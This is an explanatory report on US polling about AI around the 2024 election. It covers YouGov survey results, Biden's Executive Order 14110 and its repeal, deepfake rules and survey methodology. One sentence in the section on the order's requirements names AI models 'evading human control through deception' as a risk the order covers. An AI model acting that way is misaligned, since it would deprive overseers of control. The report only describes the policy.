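# YouGov polling of Americans on AI around the 2024 election, October to December 2024

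## Biden's AI order, Trump's pledge to revoke it, and how YouGov polls

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main policy on artificial intelligence, and Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election after promising to revoke it. The polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens about AI from 27 November to 3 December. It found that 68% wanted AI to be more regulated (34% "much more" and 34% "somewhat more"), and that 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth.

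The 68% figure measures general support for regulation. Respondents could express that support without having heard of the order, and pollsters asked about the order itself much less often.

### What the order required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its official text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects from civil rights to cyber defence. Section 4.2 bore most directly on AI companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the Commerce Department. These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples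 include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control through deception.

A company building such a model had to keep the government informed about its training plans, its security measures and who held the finished model's parameters. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. (Running flat out, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the 10²⁶ mark.)

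Section 4.2 only required companies to disclose this information. It did not require them to get permission to train or release a model, and it did not block any release based on red-team results.

Much of the rest of the order assigned federal agencies tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Treasury had to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity at financial institutions, and regulators of critical infrastructure had to assess AI risks in their sectors every year.

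The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing advanced models, inside NIST to do testing work that Biden's order had assigned to NIST. The order's provisions on testing do not name an institute, though accounts published after the election, including The Washington Times (2024) and the Benton Institute's *Trump plans to dismantle Biden AI safeguards after victory* (2024), credited the order with creating it. The institute also had no law authorizing it. Committees in both chambers of Congress had approved bills to provide one, according to *AI Under a Second Trump Administration*, a newsletter of 14 November 2024 from the law firm Mintz.

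### From a rally in Iowa to an expected repeal

Trump promised to cancel the order less than five weeks after Biden signed it, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023. Barton (2023) covered the rally for the local paper in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*. Trump said that on his first day he would "cancel" the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". He also claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had used AI to censor political speech, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI to protect free speech*. Censorship was thus his first stated reason, although the order does not deal with what social media companies take down, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content, as Defense One's *Trump pledges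 to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) pointed out.

By the following summer, the reasons for revoking the order had broadened. The Republican Party (2024) included the pledge in the economic chapter of its 8 July platform. It called the order "dangerous" and said that it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI developers. The party promised to back AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The two-sentence plank does not single out any provision of the order. When Defense One asked why the party wanted repeal, the Republican National Committee added nothing, and Trump's campaign did not reply.

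The pledge was a minor part of the platform. AI does not appear in the twenty promises that open it, and Fortune reported that Trump's only mention of AI in his 92-minute convention speech was about the electricity it would need.

After the election, observers generally expected Trump to repeal the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Washington Times that he fully expected Trump to repeal and replace it. Lawyers at Mintz thought Trump might keep the parts on national security and drop those on discrimination and bias. They also cited reports that his allies were drafting a replacement that would leave the evaluation of models largely to industry-led bodies. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as Fortune (2025) noted that week. YouGov's respondents had answered seven weeks earlier, so the order was still in force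 when they said they wanted AI more regulated "than it is now".

### The arguments over the order

Supporters of repeal mostly argued that the order threatened growth and competition. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the government could have enforced existing rules, but that the order instead made officials invent complex new burdens for small businesses and risked handing America's lead to China. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists who backed Trump, objected to the computing thresholds. Horowitz complained of efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are the arithmetic operations the thresholds count). Trump's running mate, JD Vance, worried that premature rules would entrench the big technology companies.

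Section 4.2 weakens the point about small firms, because only very well-funded developers could pay for enough computing to reach its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The point is stronger as a concern about the future, since the Commerce Department could change the threshold at any time.

A second complaint, from Senator Ted Cruz, was political. He described NIST's safety standards as an attempt to control speech through "woke" requirements. Critics could point to the order's commitment of federal AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights". Whether that commitment is radical is a political judgment.

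Thierer objected to the process behind the order, whatever the merits of its provisions. He told Defense One that Biden had claimed too much unilateral authority, which had politicised the subject and derailed bipartisan progress towards a law. In the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* (2024), he said the White House should not make AI law "by executive decree".

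Defenders replied that the order regulated fairly little. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures told Defense One that it mostly gathered information, which Congress would need to write good legislation later. This partly answers Thierer, since on this view the order was preparation for a law. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law stressed the government's own use of AI. The order made agencies test their systems for bias, and he said they would be "flying blind" without it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, told TIME that scrapping the order would feel like "going back to ground zero".

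Repeal might not have changed much in practice at first, because many of the order's deadlines had already passed by July 2024 and agencies would have to go through formal rulemaking to withdraw any final rules. An unnamed source at a technology trade association told Defense One that, apart from the reporting duty, the effect would probably be "inconsequential". Even the reporting duty had a partial substitute, because most leading developers had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety-test information voluntarily. But developers could drop a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty, and their promise would not address Brody's concern about the agencies.

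### How YouGov chooses and weights respondents

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, a large pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, rather than telephoning people at random. Any adult living in the United States can join, according to YouGov's *Methodology*, and members earn points they can exchange for small sums of money. YouGov chooses which members to invite to each survey.

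For many polls, YouGov uses sample matching, which it describes as a two-stage process (YouGov, 2026). First it draws a random "target sample" from the population it wants to study, typically using the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Then it looks in its panel for the closest match to each person drawn. If the target sample contains a 58-year-old woman in Ohio with no degree who is registered to vote, YouGov looks for a panel member like her. Although YouGov draws the target sample at random, the people who answer the poll are still volunteers.

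YouGov then weights the respondents, counting some more and others less, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, race, education and past vote. In a poll for *The Economist* on 9 to 12 November 2024, the weights ranged from 0.052 to 6.58, so the respondent with the highest weight counted about 125 times as much as the one with the lowest.

YouGov also weights on party, using the answer each panel member gave around an earlier election. *Pew Research*, a 2016 YouGov article, explains that the company has good benchmarks for party allegiance at those dates and can match them to the answers members gave at the time.

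YouGov changed this weighting after the election. When YouGov (2024) asked about the regulation of 40 industries in September 2024, it weighted on 2020 turnout and vote and on the party identification respondents had given before November 2022 (33% Democratic, 31% Republican). It did the same for YouGov's *Harris v. Trump and Biden v. Trump* (2024), a poll of 1 to 3 November. For the *Economist* poll a week later, it added the 2024 vote, set at 48% for Kamala Harris and 50% for Trump. By the AI survey of 27 November, it had also updated the party baseline to 31% Democratic and 32% Republican.

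Pollsters increasingly regard this kind of adjustment as necessary. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, began weighting to the 2024 result in June 2025 (*Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, 2025). But the adjustment means that YouGov's polls from before and after the election are based on slightly different pictures of the electorate.

The difference is probably too small to matter much here. If the old method had left a sample with five points too many Harris voters and five too few Trump voters, and the two groups differed by 20 points on a question about AI, correcting the mix would move the overall result by one point.

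### Reading the numbers

The margin of error is how far a figure is expected to vary through chance in sampling, usually at 95% confidence. For a result near 50% in a simple random sample of *n* people, it is about 98/√*n* percentage points. Uneven weights multiply it by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a March 2024 survey, had 1,145 respondents and an *s* of 0.858. That gives 2.9 × 1.32, or 3.8 points, which matches the margin YouGov published.

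Comparing two polls adds uncertainty, because both can be off. The margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so for two polls at ±4 the margin on the difference is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

A rise from 60% to 65% between two such polls could easily be chance. The share of Americans who said they used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% in the post-election survey, a larger increase than chance alone would likely produce.

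Party comparisons are shakier, because each party is only a slice of the sample. The March survey had about 375 Democrats and 352 Republicans. If the weights vary as much within each party as overall, the same formula gives margins of 6.7 and 6.9 points, and

√(6.7² + 6.9²) ≈ 9.6 points

for the difference. A party gap therefore needs to be about 10 points to stand clear of chance. In March, 53% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats expected AI to affect society negatively, a gap of 18 points that passes easily. On never using AI tools the figures were 39% and 30%, which just misses. Even 10 points is a lenient test for anyone hunting through pages of crosstabs (the tables that break results down by group), since about one comparison in twenty will pass by luck when there is no real difference.

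### The objection to opt-in samples

This arithmetic doesn't account for the possibility that people who join survey panels differ from people who don't. The most direct evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. In 2021 Pew put the same questions to three opt-in samples and three panels recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses, with almost 30,000 interviews. It checked the answers against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data, on topics such as voting, health and work. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the randomly recruited panels by 2.6. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

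Pew attributed much of the error in opt-in samples to "bogus respondents" who say yes to nearly everything. In those samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the other panels.

YouGov's main reply predates that study. In 2016 Pew compared nine opt-in surveys with its own panel, and YouGov said that it consistently outperformed its competitors on accuracy. YouGov also questioned whether Pew's panel deserved the name "probability panel". The objection has some merit, because Pew acknowledges that nobody knows how likely a randomly selected person is to join, or to keep answering after joining. To catch bogus respondents, YouGov checks for people who rush, contradict themselves or give the same answer repeatedly. In the *Economist* poll it removed 106 of the 2,008 people who started, for speed, failed attention checks or poor data.

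Pew did not name the companies behind its samples, and it weighted the samples its own way, without YouGov's matching, so its average is not a measure of YouGov's error. Its benchmarks were also mostly facts about people's lives. There is no official count of how many Americans want AI regulated, so nobody can check the 68% the same way. As a rough guide, if the 68% were too high by twice Pew's opt-in average error, the true figure would be 56%, still a majority. An error of that size in either direction would put the 36% who fear extinction anywhere from about a quarter of Americans to nearly half.

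## What voters wanted on AI regulation before the election

Eight weeks before the election, AI topped YouGov's list of industries that Americans wanted more regulated. YouGov interviewed 2,267 adult citizens online from 9 to 12 September for *Regulation of Industries* (2024). It asked each person about a random 20 of 40 industries, so 1,124 people answered about AI. The options were much more, somewhat more, somewhat less or much less regulation, or no change. The question contained no description of AI, no arguments and no reference to the order.

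Of those asked, 72% wanted more regulation of AI and 5% wanted less. Pharmaceuticals came second, with 66% wanting more regulation. Only 53% wanted more regulation of the "technology" industry, so the support for regulating AI reflected more than a general wariness of tech companies.

YouGov had last asked these questions in February 2023, when pharmaceuticals led the ranking. Support for regulating AI more had since risen by 15 points, from about 57%, while support for regulating most other industries more had hardly changed. The exceptions included professional sports, where support fell by 11 points, and groceries, where it rose by 8. Those changes have no obvious cause, so some of AI's rise could be noise too. But a generally more pro-regulation sample can't explain the rise, because it would have raised support for regulating the other industries as well.

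Biden signed the order between the two surveys, so the 72% were asking for more regulation than already existed, whether or not they knew about the order.

### A party gap in intensity

Majorities of every political group wanted more regulation of AI:

| | Much more | Somewhat more | More (total) | No change | Less (total) | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 23% | 72% | 8% | 5% | 14% |
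| Democrats | 61% | 19% | 80% | 7% | 4% | 9% |
| Independents | 48% | 22% | 70% | 8% | 4% | 17% |
| Republicans | 37% | 28% | 65% | 11% | 9% | 16% |
| Harris supporters | 64% | 19% | 83% | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| Trump supporters | 42% | 24% | 66% | 11% | 7% | 16% |

Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The gap comes entirely from those who wanted "much more" regulation, an answer Democrats were 24 points more likely to give. Republicans were 9 points more likely to choose "somewhat more". The Republicans who did not want more regulation were mostly unsure or content with things as they were, and only 9% wanted less.

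The parties were further apart on regulating firearms than on regulating AI. In the same survey, 87% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans wanted guns more regulated, a gap of 61 points, and 39% of Republicans wanted them less regulated. The gap on oil and gas was 44 points, with 70% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans wanting more regulation. Republican support for more regulation of AI was closer to the 63% who wanted pornography more regulated.

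Support for more AI regulation was higher among people aged 65 and over (79%) than among those under 30 (67%). It was nearly the same among men (71%) and women (73%).

### How a Trump supporter could want AI regulated

YouGov also asked what respondents thought the candidates wanted. About half (52%) said Trump wanted to decrease government regulation, and 49% said Harris wanted to increase it. Trump supporters were the most likely to give each answer, with 67% saying he wanted less regulation and 69% saying she wanted more. Among Harris supporters, the figures were 60% and 46%.

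These answers imply that many of Trump's supporters wanted more AI regulation while believing he wanted less. If 66% held the first view and 67% held the second, at least 33% must have held both (66 + 67 − 100), give or take sampling error.

These views are compatible because the question about the candidates concerned "government regulation" in general, and a voter can dislike regulation as a whole but make an exception for AI. YouGov found that in 24 of the 40 industries, more of Trump's supporters wanted regulation increased than decreased.

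AI also counted for little in most people's votes. Fortune noted in July that it was a popular subject but not yet a top concern for voters, so someone who preferred Trump on taxes had little reason to abandon him over AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* of 1,021 voters on 15 January 2024, respondents preferred candidates who would regulate AI but were unsure whether to trust Biden or Trump, then the likely nominees, with the issue.

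Some voters may also have wanted regulation while doubting that the government could do it well. In YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a survey of 1,043 adult citizens from 19 to 21 March, only 26% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Only 28% trusted technology companies to develop it responsibly. Someone with both doubts could want stricter rules and still welcome the repeal of Biden's.

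### Deepfakes in the campaign

The AI issue closest to the campaign was deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people. YouGov polled 1,118 registered voters about them from 26 to 28 August for the website Tech Policy Press. Bernard (2024), in *Poll Indicates Broad Support for Regulating AI-Generated Media Related to Elections*, reported that 58% believed they had seen AI-made political content in their social media feeds, up from 47% in June. Voters supported requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI by 87% to 5%, with little difference between the parties. A ban on posting deceptive AI content about federal candidates to influence an election was supported by 78%.

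On 19 September, two days after California's governor signed laws restricting deceptive AI-made election content, YouGov asked 3,338 adults two questions about such measures. In *Would you support or oppose banning people or groups from knowingly sharing…* (2024), 57% supported a ban on knowingly sharing this content in the months around an election, and 20% opposed it. In *Would you support or oppose requiring popular websites to either remove deceptive…* (2024), 65% supported making popular websites remove or label it within three days of a complaint, and 12% opposed this.

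The same company measured support for roughly the same ban at 78% in August and 57% in September. In August it asked registered voters, and the question specified an intent to sway an election or raise money. In September it asked all adults about banning "people or groups" from sharing things. The 21-point difference indicates how much wording and the choice of respondents can change a result on a policy that few people have thought about.

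Majorities of both parties were worried about AI's effect on the campaign in a survey of 9,720 adults from 26 August to 2 September, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024). The pollster Morning Consult interviewed 2,001 registered voters from 16 to 19 October for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In that poll, 55% said they had seen AI-generated fake information during the campaign, MacKenzie reported in *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They've Been Exposed to AI Misinformation*. This measures what people believed they had seen, and in the studies that Bernard cites, people told real media from AI-made media only 50% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing.

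### Polls on the order itself

The main evidence on the order comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to press for policies against catastrophic risks from AI. AIPI's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's…* reports that 69% of voters supported the order after Biden signed it and 15% opposed it. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents. YouGov had done the fieldwork for AIPI's polls in July 2023 (AI Policy Institute 2023) and September 2023, but AIPI ran this one itself. It surveyed 1,132 registered voters through Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

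AIPI's announcement gives the answers but not the question wording or the interview dates. The wording matters because many respondents had probably never heard of the order and would have judged it by the pollster's description. Describing the order as a set of safety tests will make it sound better than describing it as a set of burdens on American companies.

AIPI also has a stake in the answer. It says its core mission is to show that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, and that the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Some of its questions lean toward that view. In late June 2024 it asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" to AI and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful systems. The careful option included the benefit of keeping dangerous tools from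 terrorists and foreign adversaries. Given that wording, it is not very surprising that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose it, according to TIME.

Other questions were fairer, including one in a January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute (2025) that gave respondents arguments for cybersecurity requirements (they protect vital systems from adversaries such as China) and against them (burdensome rules deter innovation and limit access). Of those polled, 64% sided with the requirements and 15% sided against them. Support was 64% among both Republicans and Democrats.

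Ipsos, a polling company separate from AIPI, asked about the order's main aims one by one in November 2023. More than 70% of each party supported safety-testing standards for AI systems and guidance to stop AI from being used to discriminate in housing and federal programmes, according to Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*. The parties split only over more federal money for AI research, which 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported. Because Ipsos still described the aims in favourable terms, its poll does more to ease concerns about the sponsor than about the wording.

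Voters can still support AI regulation after hearing the arguments against it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave 3,610 registered voters detailed briefings on AI proposals, with arguments for and against that experts on each side had reviewed. More than eight in ten Republicans and Democrats still backed all three of its proposals on deepfakes. Deepfakes are an easy case, however, and reporting rules for AI developers might get less support after the same kind of briefing.

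Even the order's language on equity may have troubled Republican voters less than Republican politicians. In the March survey, YouGov asked whether Congress should require companies to audit their algorithms regularly for "bias and discrimination". Among Republicans, 67% said yes, compared with 83% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans may have been thinking of bias against conservatives.

### The 80% figure

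On 6 December, a month after the election and with repeal of the order expected, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024) cited an even higher figure. In a "recent" AIPI poll, 80% of voters, including 76% of Republicans, preferred mandatory safety measures and government certification of new models. The article used this result to argue that Trump should keep parts of the order.

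The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,481 voters from 1 to 5 June, with a margin of error of 5 points, and published the results in *New Poll*. The survey described four approaches to AI, ranging from a pause to letting companies develop it freely. The approach that got 80% would let a company release an advanced model only after a government board had certified that the company had dealt with extreme risks such as bioweapons. The question was not about Biden's order, which was less strict and only required disclosure.

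AIPI also said that the question forced voters to choose between the approaches, yet the 80% it reported for mandates and 24% for self-regulation add up to 104%. Either people could pick more than one option or AIPI combined several answers. A later version of the question avoids this problem, so its results are safer to quote. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that in AIPI's January 2025 poll 73% favoured mandates with approval before release, 7% preferred no regulation of developers and 20% were unsure. Support for mandates was 74% among both Democrats and Republicans.

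Voters in the June poll also held these views loosely. In *Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk*, Robertson (2024) reported for POLITICO that more than a third were still unsure whether they supported the Senate's AI "roadmap", a set of legislative priorities, after hearing what was in it. Nearly three-quarters of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans supported its federal funding for safety tests. Robertson attributed Republicans' weaker support to the roadmap's sponsor, the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. Spending may explain it just as well, since Ipsos found a similar split over research money. In the June poll, 84% of voters in both parties supported a law requiring AI labs to protect their most powerful models from theft, which would cost the government much less.

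### Voters on repeal

AIPI polled nearly 1,000 people online about Trump's pledge to repeal the order in mid-July 2024, about a week after the Republican platform adopted it. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that only 43% of Republicans favoured repeal, though that was 20 points more than among Democrats. The other 57% included people with no opinion, so not all of them supported the order.

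AIPI also offered three options for AI policy in a second Trump term. Among Trump voters, 31% wanted rules "as strict as possible", 44% wanted to remove barriers while adding regulations to make sure that AI is safe, and 3% wanted to "remove all regulations on AI". Among Biden voters, the figures were 30%, 35% and 5%. Most of the rest in both groups were unsure. Almost anyone could accept the second option as worded, but it also fits the expectation that Trump would replace the order rather than simply scrap it, so a Trump voter who chose it could favour both repeal and regulation.

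The July result is somewhat hard to reconcile with AIPI's earlier one. If 64% of Republicans supported the order in 2023, at most 36% could have wanted it scrapped, but by July 43% did. Each poll included only a few hundred Republicans, so the seven-point difference could be due to chance. Some Republicans may also have turned against the order after hearing that Trump wanted to scrap it.

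## The survey taken after Trump's victory

Most Americans still wanted AI more regulated after Trump won, but fewer wanted it "much more" regulated. In YouGov's survey of 27 November to 3 December, 34% chose "much more", down from 49% in September, a fall far larger than chance would explain. The total wanting more regulation was 68%, compared with 72% in September, a difference that could be due to chance.

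### How much of the fall is wording

In September, YouGov asked about AI in a list of industries, but after the election it asked about AI on its own. A fairer comparison is with YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 1,073 adult citizens from 14 to 18 March, which also had a standalone question: "Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be...?" YouGov's article on the post-election survey paraphrases its question, but the answers it reports use the same phrases as the March survey. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the March 2024 wording exactly, so the post-election question was very probably the same.

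| Survey | How YouGov asked about AI | Much more regulated | Somewhat more regulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 March 2024 | On its own | 41% | 26% | 67% |
| 9–12 September 2024 | In a list of industries | 49% | 23% | 72% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | On its own | 34% | 34% | 68% |

The share answering "much more" fell by 7 points between the two standalone questions, which suggests that about half of the 15-point drop since September came from the way YouGov asked the question. This estimate is rough because it assumes that opinion did not change between March and September.

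If the list did raise September's figure, it may have done so by contrast, since AI looks like an obvious candidate for strict rules next to groceries and professional sports. The list probably didn't make people keener on regulation in general. When YouGov asked the same standalone question about "the technology industry" in another survey that March, 58% wanted more regulation, compared with 53% in September's list.

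The party figures complicate this. In March, 40% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans wanted AI "much more" regulated, with no real gap between them. By September the figures were 61% and 37%. A simple wording effect should have raised both, but the Democratic figure rose by 21 points, far more than chance would explain, while the Republican figure fell by 7, which could be noise.

Perhaps the list reminded people of their party's general view of regulation, since it also included guns and oil, on which the parties disagree sharply. Or the campaign may have changed people's minds, since the Republican platform attacked Biden's order in July. Poll results by party from after the election would help show which explanation is right. If Democrats had gone back to about 40% on the standalone question, the list would be the more likely cause.

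YouGov's article gives no results by party, though, and searches did not find the survey's crosstabs, so it is unclear how Democrats and Republicans answered after the election. The gap between them in September is weak evidence, because a standalone question six months earlier had shown no such gap.

### A friendlier view of AI

The remaining 7-point fall is only just larger than chance would explain. It also came with a more favourable view of AI on almost everything else YouGov asked. YouGov's article on the March survey gives the baseline:

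| Expected effects of AI on | Positive, March 2024 | Negative, March 2024 | Positive, after the election | Negative, after the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 27% | 42% | 35% | 34% |
| The US economy | 27% | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| Their own lives | 25% | 27% | 33% | 22% |

More people also said they were hopeful about advances in AI (26%, up from 19%) and impressed by them (24%, up from 17%). Caution was still the most common feeling, at 53%.

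Americans may have become more favorable to AI for a while, or YouGov may have happened to draw a sample with more AI enthusiasts than usual. Its weighting would not correct for that, because it does not account for attitudes to AI. In three YouGov surveys in March 2024, 41% to 44% expected AI to have negative effects on society. By March 2025 that share was back at 40%, and the share choosing "much more regulated" was back at 41%. An unusual sample would explain why several answers moved together and then moved back, although events over the winter could also have caused this. If the sample was unusual, the 34% wanting "much more" regulation is more likely to be too low than too high.

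Distrust of AI's judgment changed less. After the election, 58% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, down from 62% in March. The share fell from 55% to 52% for making unbiased decisions and from 45% to 40% for providing accurate information. Each change is small enough to be due to chance.

### Use, work and age

The size of the rise in AI use, from 51% in March to 59%, depends on which March survey is used for comparison. YouGov asked the same question in three surveys between 14 and 21 March, and the answers add up to about 44%, 48% and 52% using AI tools. YouGov's 51% probably comes from the last of these, before rounding.

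The share who "never" used AI tools varied much less across those surveys, from 34% to 37%. Most of the difference was in the share who weren't sure, which ranged from 14% to 20%. Many respondents evidently didn't know whether something they used counted as an AI tool. Use probably rose over the year, since 59% is above all three earlier figures, and the increase was between 7 and 15 points.

Among full-time and part-time workers, 28% were concerned that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, and 62% were not. YouGov said the share who were concerned had been steady at 34% or 35% in earlier polls. Those polls also covered salary cuts, which YouGov's article on the post-election survey does not mention, so a narrower question may explain some of the decline. YouGov suggested that worry was low because few people had seen such losses. Only 13% knew anyone, themselves included,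 who had lost work to AI, and 2% had lost work themselves.

Older Americans were more pessimistic about AI in general. Among those aged 65 and over, 48% expected it to harm society, compared with 31% of younger adults, and 38% expected it to harm the economy, compared with 24%. Adults under 30 were the most positive: 53% believed AI's overall effect on society was good, compared with 31% of everyone older. But 38% of workers under 30 feared losing work to AI, compared with 25% of older workers.

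### Extinction concern since 2023

Concern that AI will end the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% after the election:

| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% |

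YouGov ran the second April poll in response to criticism of the first. In the first, respondents answered two other questions before the one on extinction. One was about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The other was about a six-month pause in AI development and mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics could reasonably object that these earlier questions put people in a fearful mood, and that the extinction question assumed AI could end humanity.

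YouGov therefore dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction question. It first asked how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within various periods from 10 years to a million, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked how likely AI and eight other possible causes, such as nuclear war and asteroids, were to end humanity. For each cause, it asked how concerned respondents were unless they had answered "impossible", as one in ten did for AI. Concern about AI was still 46%, so the original result did not depend on the leading questions.

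The revised poll also showed that the level of concern is hard to interpret. While 43% were concerned about humanity ending in general, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about nuclear extinction is worried about extinction. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, a bias that makes a specific story seem more likely than the general case that includes it. Every survey in the table names AI as the cause, so all of them probably overstate how much people worry about AI ending humanity when they aren't prompted. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

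The trend is more informative than the level. YouGov (2023) found 43% that November, and each change from one survey to the next is small enough to be chance. The whole 10-point decline is too large for that, because the combined margin of error for the second April poll and the post-election survey is about 5 points. Some of the decline could still come from what preceded the question. Both April polls had respondents thinking about catastrophe before the AI question, whereas in March 2024 it followed questions about regulation and AI's intelligence. The 37% in March 2025 suggests that at least the post-election figure was not a fluke.

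Most of the drop in concern up to March 2024 seems to have come from young people. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. By March 2024, the figures were 38% and 33%. The 22-point drop among young adults is larger than chance would produce, even with only about 150 young respondents. But Pew found that opt-in samples are least reliable for this age group, and part of the 2023 figure may reflect careless answers. In the revised April poll, one in ten respondents were concerned about all nine threats, including an alien invasion.

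After the election, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. This group was 12% of the sample, or about 130 people, so its margin of error is roughly 11 points. The figures imply that about 34% of everyone else was concerned, and the 15-point difference is just large enough to be statistically significant. Similarly, in April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

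These results fit poorly with the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it. However, they don't show that expertise leads to concern, because respondents rated their own knowledge. People who follow AI news closely will have seen more arguments about extinction, and may count that as knowing a great deal. Someone who picks the top answer to every question would also be in this group.

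### Whether YouGov asked about revoking the order

YouGov's article on the survey does not mention Executive Order 14110. YouGov's regular polls for *The Economist* include no questions on AI or the order among the first 28 of the 6 to 7 November poll (The Economist/YouGov, 2024) or the first 25 of the 9 to 12 November poll. Respondents rated the importance of 16 issues in the first poll and 15 in the second, and AI was not on either list. The closest question was about what decided the election. It did not mention AI, but 48% of respondents called misinformation very important.

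This check does not cover the later questions in those two polls, or the *Economist* polls from 17 November to the end of December, so YouGov may have asked about the revocation in those. On 21 November, it asked 5,007 adults how letting an AI chatbot help with their decisions would affect their lives (YouGov, 2024), but that question was not about policy.

### What Gallup and Morning Consult found

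Gallup and its partner Telescope surveyed 3,975 American adults about AI at almost exactly the same time, from 26 November to 4 December. The main objection to YouGov's sample does not apply to Gallup's, because Gallup recruits its panel by contacting people at random, by telephone and post, and does not let people sign themselves up.

Many Americans told Gallup they expected AI to harm jobs, social life and security over the next five years, according to a press release printed in The Bradford Era (2025), whereas YouGov's respondents were evenly split on AI's effects on society. This could be another sign that YouGov's sample was unusually friendly to AI, but the questions also differed. Asking about jobs and security brings specific dangers to mind, while people asked about "society" are free to think of benefits.

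Gallup asked who should deal with AI's harms, and most people wanted business and government to share the work. The exception was national security, for which 62% gave the government the main responsibility, according to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025). Gallup's Ellyn Maese told Axios that the public was rejecting the usual choice between government rules and self-regulation. This is compatible with YouGov's 68%, since someone can want stricter rules and still expect companies to do their part. But Gallup didn't ask whether there should be more regulation, so its results can't confirm YouGov's figure.

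Gallup's survey also helps explain why so many people were unsure whether they used AI. It counted navigation apps, social media feeds and virtual assistants as products with AI features, and found that 99% of Americans had used such a product in the past week. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025) reported that many didn't realise it. YouGov's 59% is therefore better read as the share who thought they used AI tools.

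A third survey, by Morning Consult for the technology industry group TechNet, found much more positive views of AI. It covered 4,005 adults from 21 to 24 November, with a margin of error of 2 points. According to Axios (2024), three in five said that AI would help the United States compete with other countries, and a majority agreed that it could strengthen national security. By comparison, 36% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to be good for the economy. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people can believe that AI will help their country against its rivals while doubting that it will make them better off.

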